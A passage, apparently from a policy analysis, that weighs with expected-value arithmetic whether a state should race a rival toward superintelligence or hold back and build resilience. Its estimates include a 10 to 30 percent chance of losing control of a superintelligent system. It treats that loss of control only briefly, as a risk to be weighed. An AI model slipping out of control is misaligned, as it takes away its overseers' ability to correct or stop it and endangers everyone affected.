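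With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state that is sure its rival will race should race too, since racing then gives it 1 and holding back gives it 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on this case because they consider it unrealistic. They wrote in 2025 that governments were investing little in frontier AI and that researchers still moved freely between leading laboratories and countries, neither of which they would expect in a real race. They also say that a state that races can provoke its rival into racing.

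Their reply is reasonable in peacetime but less helpful to a government at war, which may have good evidence that its enemy will not stop. But racing may still be the worse choice. Suppose an unopposed rival would take its time and have a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a race would raise that chance to 30 percent whoever won. If the state holds back, it faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of foreign dominance. If it races with even odds of winning, it faces a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and a 35 percent chance of foreign dominance. Holding back is then better if catastrophe is more than 2.75 times as bad as foreign dominance, even before counting the danger to the state's own form of government.

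A state may also be able to make coming second less harmful. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is to make the country's AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win or slow the race. If such measures, or nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, reduced the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which a state level with a racing rival would pause would fall from 8.9 to 5.9. That threshold is still demanding, but the state could take these measures without its rival's agreement.
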